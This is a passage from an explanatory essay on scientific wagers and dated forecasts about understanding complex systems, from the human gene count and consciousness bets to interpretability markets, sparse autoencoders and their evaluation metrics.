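Jonas and Kording had a perfect map, perfect predictions and the power to change any part, but these milestones did not give them an explanation. The misleading results matter as much as the missing ones, because someone who didn't know how the chip worked could easily mistake a "Donkey Kong transistor" for a discovery. So when researchers claim to understand a system, a judge should ask whether their method gives the right answers on a similar system whose workings are known. Jonas and Kording propose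 using processors for such tests. *A dynamical perspective* describes a similar problem in cell biology, where researchers have a great deal of data on gene activity but often no satisfying account of how genes control one another.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors in ways that call for caution. Brains evolved, their neurons are noisy, and a neuron typically has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one kind of transistor and no randomness, and researchers can reach every part of it. They concede that studying what individual components respond to may make more sense in brains than in chips, because brain regions seem more specialized, but they suspect that this specialization is partly an illusion.

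The experiments were also crude. A game uses many parts of the chip at once, and disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Neuroscientists would follow up a strange result, for instance by trying more games, and would probably find that the Donkey Kong transistor wasn't specific to that game. Jonas and Kording agree about the games, but reply that neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that uses only one kind of computation either.

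They also accept that better theories would have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for them. Lappalainen's fly models support this point, since they worked well only when the researchers supplied the circuit's task. For most of the brain, nobody can yet state the task so precisely. Developers choose the training task for artificial neural networks, yet Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that the more complex ones were still "completely opaque".

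## Scientists' wagers on understanding, 1998 to 2029

In a wager, a second party wants the forecast to fail and so has a reason to care how it is worded. Nobody had bet against Henry Markram, so only his reputation suffered when his simulated brain failed to appear. Scientists have made wagers about genes, consciousness and embryos. A database count settled the wager about genes, and the loser conceded the one about consciousness. The wager about embryos is due in 2029, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, may have to judge it.

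### The number of human genes

In May 2000 the bioinformatician Ewan Birney went round a genome meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York with a notebook, asking people to bet a dollar on how many genes humans have. Hugues Roest Crollius had just shocked the meeting with his group's estimate of roughly 30,000, based on a comparison of human and pufferfish DNA. Most of the audience expected far more. A simple worm had nearly 20,000 genes, and most geneticists assumed that a human needed many more. Birney remembers thinking "This guy's mad!", as Ledbetter and Utz recount in *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)*.

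Published estimates of the number of human genes then ranged from 30,000 to more than 120,000 (Dunham, 2000, *The Gene Guessing Game*). Two teams used the same kind of evidence, large collections of gene fragments, but arrived at 35,000 and 120,000. The first 228 bets averaged 62,598 genes, according to Foresight Institute's *Gene scientists bet on size of human genome*. The contest eventually drew more than 460 bets.

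The bettors also disagreed about what a gene is, so Birney added a footnote to the rules whenever someone brought him an awkward case, and he ended up with many footnotes. Genome Biology's *Who'll sweep the Gene Sweepstake?* (2003) lists several. Only genes that code for proteins counted, because the organizers thought genes that produce only RNA would be too hard to assess in time. The rules also excluded genes in the mitochondria, which have their own DNA, and "selfish" genes that merely copy themselves across the genome.

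The official count came from Ensembl, a gene database that Birney had helped to create, which listed 24,847 genes in 2003. Lee Rowen of the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle had come closest with a guess of 25,947, partly because a gigantic gene on chromosome 14 had suggested that genes were larger, and therefore fewer, than people thought. Rowen received half of the $1,200 and two other people with low guesses shared the rest, although under the rules the person with the closest guess should have won all of it unless there was a tie.

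Birney had organized the contest, placed a bet and helped to build the database used to decide it, which would be a serious conflict of interest if the stakes were higher. His own bet, 49,551, did not win.

The choice of database mattered a great deal. Science (2003) compared Ensembl's total with those of three rival programs. The highest was 45,000, but the creator of that program admitted that it found too many genes. The table adds the latest figures from GENCODE (2026), the catalogue that Ensembl now uses.

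| Source of the count | Genes | Would Rowen still have won? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembl, 2003 (official) | 24,847 | Yes |
| Twinscan, 2003 | 25,600 | Yes |
| GeneID, 2003 | 32,400 | No |
| GENSCAN, 2003 | 45,000 | No |
| GENCODE, 2026, protein-coding genes | 19,442 | Yes |
| GENCODE, 2026, protein-coding and RNA genes | 62,935 | No |

The last figure is the sum of three of GENCODE's categories and is very close to the average of the first 228 bets. This is a coincidence, because those people were betting on protein-coding genes. The average bet was about two and a half times too high under the footnote that excluded RNA genes, but would now be very close without that footnote.

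The 2003 count was provisional, as Jean Weissenbach, who directed the French sequencing centre Genoscope, said at the time, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Birney considered extending the contest by five years, but the rules required a winner in 2003, so people had bet on what Ensembl would show that year. Later analyses lowered the estimate to 20,500 genes in 2007 and 19,000 in 2014, according to *CHESS*. Rowen had made the lowest bet, so these revisions would not have changed the winner.

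Waiting for agreement would have taken a very long time. According to *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, the three main databases still differ on 2,603 of the 21,871 genes that at least one of them lists as protein-coding. Salzberg (2018) writes in *Open questions* that a comprehensive definition of a gene would probably take many pages.

### A signature of consciousness

Christof Koch had been looking for the neural correlates of consciousness, meaning the smallest set of events in the brain that is enough for a particular experience, such as seeing red. In 1998, in a bar in Bremen after a day of lectures about consciousness, he bet David Chalmers a case of wine that someone would find such a set within 25 years.

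Neither of them kept a written record of the terms that they could find later, and by 2017 both had forgotten the details, according to New Scientist (2018). The journalist Per Snaprud then remembered interviewing Chalmers the morning after the bet, and found the tape. On it Chalmers describes the signature as "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties" and adds that he thinks they said fewer than ten. An intrinsic property might be a neuron's pattern of firing or the genes that are active in it. Chalmers was recalling the terms a few hours after the bet, following a night without sleep. His recollection was the only early record of them, but Koch accepted it.

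Looser versions of the bet have also circulated. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* says Koch bet on a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness, with no limit on the number of neurons or properties. The difference mattered because Koch's views had changed. By 2018 he favoured integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it combines information into more than the sum of its parts. On this theory the best candidate was a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, and Koch suggested that the way its neurons connect could be the intrinsic property. Chalmers objected that connections belong to a network, not to particular neurons, and doubted that the hot zone was a small set. Koch replied that genes shape the connections, which makes the line between intrinsic and extrinsic hard to draw. This was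 a reasonable reply, but Koch also agreed that he was unlikely to win.

The main evidence available in 2023 came from an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. One of the theories tested was global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes the front of the cortex. Science 2.0's *25 years later consciousness wager settled* notes that six laboratories followed a plan registered in advance.

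The researchers published the full results in *Nature* in April 2025. They had shown faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols to 256 people for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity in three ways.

| | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Activity at the back of the cortex lasted about as long as the image | Activity at the front of the cortex carried some information about the image |
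| Not supported | Areas at the back would stay synchronized for as long as the image was visible | The front would become active again when the image disappeared |

Neither group of supporters gave up its theory. The experiment was much better designed than the bet, but it did not test the bet's condition. Even if every prediction of integrated information theory had come true, Chalmers could still have objected that the hot zone was neither a small set of neurons nor defined by the neurons' intrinsic properties.

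Koch conceded at a conference in New York in June 2023, almost two years before the full results appeared. He gave Chalmers a bottle of 1978 Madeira on stage, according to an account in *Science* that a reader quoted on Leiter Reports (2023). He was probably right to concede under any version of the terms. Conceding was also convenient, because a panel of experts might have struggled to agree. That September, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

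Koch then offered a new bet, which Chalmers accepted, that the field would have "clarity" by 2048, when Koch will be 91 and Chalmers 82. As reported, these terms are vaguer than the 1998 terms on the tape, which at least named a type of object that researchers could look for. Both men can decide what they meant by "clarity" after seeing the results.

Even if Koch had won, consciousness would have remained unexplained. Chalmers told New Scientist that finding a correlate is different from finding an explanation, and he expected a fundamental theory to take 100 or 200 years. In the terms used for sleep, the bet was about a map milestone rather than an explanation milestone.

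### Every detail of one organism

The developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert made a more ambitious prediction in an answer published by the online magazine Edge in 2009. He wrote that scientists would one day be able to take a fertilized human egg and picture every detail of the newborn baby, but he gave no date. After a debate with Rupert Sheldrake, a former plant biologist, he agreed to a bet with a deadline and an easier target.

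According to Edge's *What can DNA tell us?* (2009), Wolpert bet that by 1 May 2029 biologists would be able to start from the genome of a fertilized egg and work out "all the details" of the resulting organism, abnormalities included, for at least one animal or plant. The winner gets a case of 2005 port, and the Royal Society will be asked to adjudicate "if the outcome is not obvious".

Read literally, the word "all" makes the bet almost impossible for Wolpert to win, because chance affects development even in the worm *C. elegans*, whose cells divide in almost exactly the same pattern in every individual. One of two particular cells helps to form the worm's egg-laying opening and the other becomes part of the uterus, but which does which varies at random between worms with identical genomes, so nobody could predict it from the genome. A looser reading, such as "all the details that do not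 depend on chance", would make Wolpert more likely to win, but the terms do not include that qualification.

The freedom to choose the organism, by contrast, helps Wolpert's side, which needs only one success among more than a million known species. Wroe (2009), in *I'll bet you a case of fine port I'm right*, reports that Wolpert had in mind "some quite simple animal, like a worm". This creates a loophole, because a biologist given the genome of *C. elegans* could recognize the species and copy the adult's anatomy from a textbook. The biologist would be right about nearly every cell without understanding how any of them develop. The terms set no baseline that would exclude this. A better version might have required biologists to predict the effects of new mutations before anyone had grown the mutant worms.

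It is also unclear whether "given the genome" allows a prediction to use other information. In many turtles, nest temperature determines sex, though Wolpert's side could choose a different species. In any species, the fertilized egg contains proteins and RNA from the mother that direct the first steps of development.

Sheldrake (2009) opened his case against Wolpert in *What can DNA tell us?* by arguing that nobody could compute how proteins fold, and that predicting how millions of molecules form a cell would be far harder. AI systems now predict the structures of most single proteins, though not from first principles, which Sheldrake thought the bet required. The second problem remains unsolved. With less than two and a half years left, nobody has come close to predicting a whole animal or plant from its genome, so Sheldrake will very probably win.

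That would not be evidence for Sheldrake's own theory, which is that "morphogenetic fields" not inherited through genes organize development. According to the press release that Boing Boing published, Wolpert believed that DNA, proteins and other molecules could in principle explain all of biology. He could believe this and still think 20 years was too short, and apparently he did, since he told Wroe that 40 years was more likely. His side of the bet is therefore a poor guide to the probability he would have stated.

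Wolpert also said that he would not be alive in 2029 and so did not care about the result. He died in January 2021, aged 91. The published terms do not cover the death of either man, and it is unclear who would argue Wolpert's side if the outcome were disputed.

### Counts, concessions and outside judges

A database count takes the least effort of the three methods and is the easiest for outsiders to check. It would also work for a bet among hundreds of strangers, who would be unlikely to concede one by one. But someone has to choose the definition and the database first, and GeneSweep shows that these choices can decide the winner. The method is also little use until researchers have something to count. Koch and Chalmers included a number in their bet, but there was no list of neurons to apply it to.

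A concession can settle a badly worded bet. Koch's was persuasive because he lost wine and some pride by making it, and he would have known as well as anyone if his side had a good case. But if he had insisted that the hot zone met the terms, Chalmers would have had no one to appeal to. Other forecasters also learn little from a friendly concession, because the loser doesn't have to say which condition failed or how close it came to being met.

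An outside institution can give a verdict when the bettors can't agree or have died. The Royal Society should outlast both bettors, although it isn't fully independent, since Wolpert was a fellow. The bigger problem is that Wolpert and Sheldrake gave it no criteria for judging. If a laboratory publishes an impressive simulation of a worm in early 2029, the society will have to decide what "all the details" means after seeing the simulation. It could also decline to judge, because the announcement says only that it "will be asked".

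Wolpert and Sheldrake were sensible to involve the judge only if the outcome is unclear. But they should have agreed in 2009 on the organism, a list of features and an acceptable error rate, and obtained the society's consent to judge while both men were alive.

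## First dated forecasts about understanding neural networks, 2016 to 2025

In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for AI systems that could explain their decisions. DARPA planned how to judge the results much better than Wolpert and Sheldrake did, with a four-year schedule, a list of measures and an independent evaluator. Most later forecasts about understanding neural networks were less formal. Researchers answered survey questions, bet play money or posted lists of predictions on internet forums.

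### DARPA's explainable AI program

DARPA wanted people who depend on an AI system to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" it. For example, an analyst might have to decide which of the system's recommendations to pursue. Eleven teams began building systems in May 2017, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), the program's manager, Gunning, listed five things to measure: users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance on a task, whether they trusted the system when they should, and whether they could correct its errors. The mental model comes closest to understanding. Evaluators could test it with what-if questions, asking users what the system would do next and how to change its behaviour. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, also describes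 baselines, including a state-of-the-art system that gives no explanations. But DARPA's milestones were demonstrations, reports and software, and none included a target for how much better users had to do.

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* as the program ended. The clearest failure was that the psychologists did not produce a computational model of explanation, which was due after 24 months. This proved "a bridge too far", and they produced descriptive models instead. DARPA also dropped its plan to test the teams' systems on common problems, because exploring a wide range of problems seemed more valuable. That may have been good for research, but it made the methods hard to compare. The evaluators' scoring system rated how well the teams had designed their experiments, not how well the explanations worked.

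About 12,700 people took part in those experiments. Turek, who took over the program from Gunning, reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that users preferred systems with explanations, but performed better with them only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. In one experiment, an AI that looked for collapsed lungs justified its decisions by showing radiologists similar cases. The radiologists could then predict the AI's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. They had reached a prediction milestone without needing to know anything about the network's internal workings.

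### A survey question about 2028

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Of these, 912 answered a question about whether, for typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028, it would be "possible for users to know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". Of the 912, 20% gave this better than even odds. The median answer was "unlikely", which meant a probability between 10% and 40%.

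The researchers were somewhat more hopeful about 2043. Their median answer on whether people could trust AI systems to explain their actions accurately was "even chance" (40–60%). But that question required only that "at least some" leading systems have this ability, so the extra 15 years may not explain the whole difference.

The survey defined knowing the true reasons to mean that the AI itself gives a correct account, intelligible to people, of how it reached its decision. By this definition, the forecast could fail even if researchers found out exactly why a system made a choice, because the system's own explanation could still be wrong. To check that an explanation is correct, whoever judges the forecast in 2028 must already know the true reasons, at least for some test cases. The survey did not specify who would judge the forecast, whether a "user" may have expert tools, or how often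 the explanations must be right.

Because respondents answered in ranges, the median respondent's Brier score can only be given as a range, from 0.01 to 0.16 if the answer turns out to be no and from 0.36 to 0.81 if it is yes. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting and that wording affects answers a great deal. For example, respondents expected machines that outperform humans at every task in 17 years when asked for a date, but in 34 years when asked for the probability by a given date. The phrase "true reasons" probably leaves even more room for such effects.

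### Three markets on Manifold

In December 2022 Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) was a prediction market on the share that would be solved. When the market opened in July 2023, a public table listed existing work on 12 of the problems. By the deadline it listed work on 29, or 14.5%, which the market's creator rounded down to resolve the market at 14%.

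This is one of the few forecasts about interpretability that anyone could check by counting. Its title refers to problems researchers had "solved", but under the rules a problem counted if it had existing work, which could mean a full solution or a first attempt. The count also depended on somebody keeping the table up to date. It is a reasonably good measure of how many of the problems had attracted some work, and that number rose by about one a month.

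The title of Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* suggests a similar measure for GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but the market's rules never define a percentage. The market can only resolve yes, once the research community agrees that it understands the model, and it stays open until then. The rules are also inconsistent, since one passage requires researchers to understand "the majority" of GPT-2's computations and another requires full understanding. A trader pointed out that the question in the title differs from the one in the rules. The price was 33%, but this is neither an estimate of how much of GPT-2 researchers understand nor a probability for any particular year.

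The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the Manifold question *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern…?* and made himself the judge. The question is whether anyone will find something inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006, a year he chose because it came before the rise of deep learning. It was prompted by a study that had located a fact about the Eiffel Tower inside a language model and edited it so that the model treated the tower as being in Rome. Yudkowsky was unimpressed because early AI programmers could have written the same fact as a line of code. He wanted researchers to find something that helps explain how language models do things older programs could not, such as hold a realistic conversation.

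Traders and other researchers have come up with several candidates:

- Some transformers, the type of network behind language models, invented an optimization method that the researchers who decoded it called novel. But they were simplified networks trained on mathematical problems, and the market requires a language model.
- Language models tag people and their attributes with matching internal labels, which lets them keep track of who lives where. Another trader replied that AI programs could already do this with expressions such as "lives(Alice,Paris)".
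- Language models represent the locations of cities in a way that researchers can read as map coordinates. Yudkowsky had ruled this out in advance, because video games used coordinates long before 2006.
- One of Anthropic's Claude models adds two numbers by estimating the size of the sum and working out its last digit in parallel. This is not how schools teach addition, but each part is familiar.

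The last candidate points to a weakness in the question. As researchers explain a strange mechanism in more detail, they tend to break it into familiar parts. One trader wondered whether everything in a language model consists of about a dozen familiar things. If so, researchers could understand the whole model and the market would still resolve as no.

It is also hard to predict what Yudkowsky would accept. A trader who was considering doing the research asked for the simplest example of a behaviour whose explanation would count, and Yudkowsky answered, "Being able to talk like a person." However, he sold all his shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, which Ewan Birney had not avoided in the contest about genes. The price on Manifold fell from 26% when 789 people had traded to 11% when 802 had. Less than four weeks remain before the deadline.

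### How sparse autoencoders work

Other forecasters made predictions about one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of a few thousand numbers. The model seems to represent many more concepts than the list has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts and is usually hard to interpret on its own. An SAE is a separate, simpler network meant to disentangle these concepts by rewriting the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

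Suppose *x* is the model's list of numbers. The SAE calculates a strength *f*ᵢ for each feature *i* in the dictionary, and most of the strengths are zero. Each feature also has a direction *v*ᵢ, which is a list of numbers as long as *x*. The SAE then rebuilds *x* by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths, starting from a fixed list *b*:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

In a common version, researchers train the SAE to make the following quantity as small as possible, while keeping the length of each direction fixed:

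$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part is the error in the rebuilt list. The second part penalizes the SAE for using many features at once, and researchers choose λ to set the size of the penalty. If λ is large, only a few features are active at a time. This makes them easier to read, but the rebuilt list is less accurate.

The SAE is trained without labels for its features, so researchers work out what each one means afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it. They can also test a feature by steering, which Anthropic describes as adding a constant amount of the feature's direction to the model's internal state and observing how the output changes.

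In May 2024 Anthropic published a paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with up to 34 million features, trained on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge. According to *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Anthropic thought the method had two main advantages over older ones: researchers need to build the dictionary of features only once per model, and they can find things they were not looking for.

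### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, published ten predictions about the Anthropic paper on 5 May 2024, about two weeks before it appeared. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen…?* reproduces them in full. Casper thought interpretability researchers had already done what the first three described elsewhere. The other seven would have been more useful in practice, and for several of them Casper named a baseline that the SAE would have to beat.

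Casper judged that the first three predictions came true and the rest did not. He then scored the paper against his expectations, adding 1 − *p* points for each prediction that came true and subtracting *p* points for each that did not, where *p* was the probability he had given it.

| What the paper would contain | Probability | Came true? | Points for the paper | Squared error of the forecast |
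|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down has the expected effect | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning a model through its features beats other cheap methods | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
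| With the SAE attached, a model loses abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in that data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Using the SAE to detect unusual inputs | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
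| Editing behaviours that nobody had hand-picked | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| **Total, or average for the last column** | **3.74 expected** | **3** | **−0.74** | **0.022** |

The paper's score of −0.74 is the three predictions that came true minus the 3.74 that Casper expected. He concluded that the paper had "underperformed" his expectations. But his Brier score was excellent, at about 0.022. Giving every item a 30% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.21.

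These numbers are compatible because they measure different things. A forecaster gets a good Brier score by giving low probabilities to things that don't happen, even things everyone had hoped for. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred diseases a 1% chance of a cure this year will get a nearly perfect score of 0.0001 if none is cured. Casper's points for the paper depend on what he expected beforehand. A sceptic who agreed about the first three items but gave the other seven 1% each would have given the same paper +0.19.

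The shortfall is also small enough to be due to chance. If Casper's probabilities were right and the ten outcomes were independent, the total would typically differ from its expected value by about one, and there was a 33% chance that none of the seven harder items would come true. His Brier score is equally weak evidence of skill, since all ten outcomes depended on a single paper.

Casper's best argument for disappointment is therefore that Anthropic had shown hand-picked examples without comparing SAEs with other ways of doing the same job. That argument doesn't depend on the score. He also worried that Anthropic did the research more for publicity than for practical safety. One reader replied that it was valuable in itself to learn that the method works on a large model. Others blamed outsiders for exaggerating, such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had told policymakers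 that recent advances "have resolved" the problem of AI being a black box. Anthropic's researchers had clearly said that the problem wasn't resolved.

The follow-up market on Manifold allowed another year and counted work by anyone in the field. It would resolve as yes if researchers publicly accomplished at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Three had already happened, so a yes required five of the seven harder ones. Traders at one point put the chance at 16%. After the deadline, the market's creator presumed that it hadn't happened, waited several days for objections, and resolved it as no on 2 June. This method takes little effort and probably gave the right answer here, but it relies on someone who wants a yes to look for qualifying results.

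### "The next paper"

Later in 2024 Casper published a second list, with eight predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This time every item required the SAE to compete with appropriate baselines. Casper gave 60% to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data. He had given a similar item only 25% in May, so he had become more optimistic despite his disappointment. He gave the other seven items, which included finding new ways to attack a model and detecting unusual inputs, between 10% and 20% each.

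The eight probabilities add up to 165%. Several of the events could happen together, so the sum means that Casper expected an average of 1.65 of them in one paper. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought the sum should be well under 100%, at least for a paper from his own company. He wrote that his colleagues would probably publish a good result on any one item without waiting for others, and that they might also publish negative results or work on something else.

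Shah's deeper objection was to the phrase "the next paper", which makes the result depend on how a team divides its work into publications. He recommended asking instead whether each thing would happen by a certain date. Another reader added that a forecast about the next big paper gives very little information if nobody knows when the paper will appear. Casper partly agreed, and promised not to complain if the next paper did only one thing and did it really well.

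An example of the problem came soon after, in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team published some of the most relevant evidence on Casper's question as informal notes that it had decided not to turn into a paper. A strict judge might have ignored the notes and waited for other evidence.

### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Around the time of Casper's second list, Nanda opened a prediction market on whether SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines within a year on a downstream task, meaning one that people care about for reasons other than interpretability. Casper, who described it as a Metaculus market, praised its rules and thought its 63% probability was surprisingly low. The main evidence arrived within a few months, much of it from Nanda's own team and collaborators.

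The usual baseline was a linear probe, which is trained on examples with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless" to find the direction in the model's activations that best separates the two groups. Training a probe takes little compute, but it can only detect concepts that someone has already labelled.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), who wrote Google DeepMind's notes, tested whether SAEs could help recognize harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests came with jailbreaks, text designed to trick a model into complying. The researchers trained their methods on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They expected the SAE to do better on these new prompts, reasoning that a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

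| Method | Familiar types of prompt | New sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's own numbers | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| Best single SAE feature | Worse than the linear probe | Worse, though sometimes close |
| Five or more SAE features together | Almost perfect | Worse than the linear probe |

The team had predicted the opposite result. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations helped, but not enough to catch up.

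The SAEs did help the researchers notice that harmful and harmless prompts in the original data differed in irrelevant details, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The researchers removed these differences before the final comparison. Removing them slightly biased the test against the SAEs, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned the wrong patterns. But the researchers thought they could probably have found the problem without an SAE, given more time.

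Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test on 113 datasets. They made the task difficult in four ways: few examples, very unequal groups, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods and picking the best method for each case did not consistently improve the results. Simple methods could also detect the irrelevant patterns that SAEs had seemed especially good at finding.

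The two studies are not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But both had put a lot of work into SAEs and had good reason to hope for a better result. Other teams had also found that SAEs did poorly at making models forget dangerous knowledge and at steering them.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* explains how researchers could have missed this for so long. Most studies had judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's internal numbers and how well the model worked with the rebuilt version. An SAE can improve on both of these proxies without helping anyone do something useful.

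Google DeepMind's team decided to give SAEs a lower priority. Nanda stressed that the harmful-prompt test was only one reason. SAEs had other known faults, such as missing some concepts, and after so much work their few successes seemed narrow or contrived. One was recognizing whether a text is a regular expression, a search pattern that programmers use. That might count as "a downstream task" under the wording of Nanda's market, but it is not really what Casper had in mind when he said he would bet on yes.

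Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson from its test. Marks argued that even an SAE that found every concept in a model perfectly might not beat a linear probe at classifying prompts, because classifiers based on a few concepts don't necessarily work better on new data. Marks would have chosen tasks where researchers have no labelled examples of what they want to find or remove, since a linear probe can't be trained without them. This is a fair criticism of the task. Nanda replied that recognizing harmful requests is a job people care about, and that the size of the gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

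Marks had also worked on the study on which Casper modeled his third prediction. It used an SAE to stop a classifier from relying on people's gender when predicting their profession, without using gender labels. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was therefore easier than expected and the result less convincing, but still thought that SAEs might help on harder versions of the problem.

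The interpretability result that impressed Casper most came from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, rather than a language model, and did not involve SAEs. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to skilled human players, who found them useful. This is close to the before-and-after test of explanation that Barman and colleagues prefer, because it checks whether people can use what the researchers say they have understood.

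After the setbacks of early 2025, people still made larger promises. In April, Anthropic's chief executive set an interpretability target for 2027. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers stopped expecting one technique to explain everything. Different teams had found different features in the same AI, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

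SAEs are still in use. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool", though this is the opinion of people who use them rather than a comparison with a baseline. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines a possible reason for the disappointing results. Growing evidence suggests that many concepts lie along curves or surfaces rather than single directions. The days of the week, for example, form a circle inside some language models. An SAE may have to split such a circle among several features, and a researcher who reads them one at a time could easily miss that they belong together.

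## Measures that could carry an interpretability milestone, 2022 to 2026

For years, researchers judged improvements to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by measures that turned out to be poor guides to whether SAEs were useful. Interpretability forecasters risk the same mistake because every measure they could use is a proxy for understanding. Five of these measures have enough published results to give forecasters a starting point.

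| Measure | What researchers do | Milestone it could mark |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace part of a model's activity with a simplified version and see how much performance survives | Map |
| Circuit faithfulness | Overwrite everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives | Map, checked by intervention |
| Compact proofs | Use an explanation to prove how accurate a model is | Explanation, so far only for very small models |
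| Prediction from explanations | See whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do | Prediction, and explanation if people do better with it than without it |
| Planted-problem audits | Hide a flaw in a model and see whether others find it | Explanation, if the auditors must find the cause as well as the odd behaviour |

### Loss recovered

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. To test an SAE, researchers replace the model's activity at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, let the rest of the model run normally, and measure the loss again. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual formula, here in simpler notation:

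$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

*L*<sub>zero</sub> is the loss when researchers set all the activity at that layer to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than deleting the activity scores 0%.

A high loss-recovered score can hide a large drop in ability. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE raised the loss of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, from 2.967 to 3.205. If zeroing the layer left the model guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens, its loss would be ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8, and loss recovered would be 1 − 0.238/7.85, or 97%. But with the SAE in place, Pythia-6.9B did slightly worse than Pythia-1.4B, a model from the same family with a fifth as many parameters, which had a loss of 3.190 in the same test.

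The percentage is so high because it is measured against an extremely weak baseline, a model with a whole layer set to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made this point in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* about their own 16-million-feature SAE, which recovered 98.2% of the loss of OpenAI's GPT-4. The resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They recommended reporting this 10% figure, which is much more informative. Outsiders can rarely calculate it, though, because it requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of computing power.

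In the nine models covered by *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs raised the loss by between 0.08 and 0.24. Letting one dominant direction in the model's activations bypass the SAE cut that increase by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 11% in each of the other eight.

An average can also hide a complete failure on some tasks. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes SAEs for a model that answers questions about images. They scored about as well on loss recovered as SAEs for text-only models. When the SAE's output replaced the model's activity for the image alone, the model answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. When it replaced the activity for the text too, accuracy fell to near chance, probably because the SAE had been trained mostly on captions and simple instructions.

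An SAE could get a perfect score without helping anyone understand the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one feature active at a time. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table with an entry for every state of the model, and it wouldn't show how those states are related.

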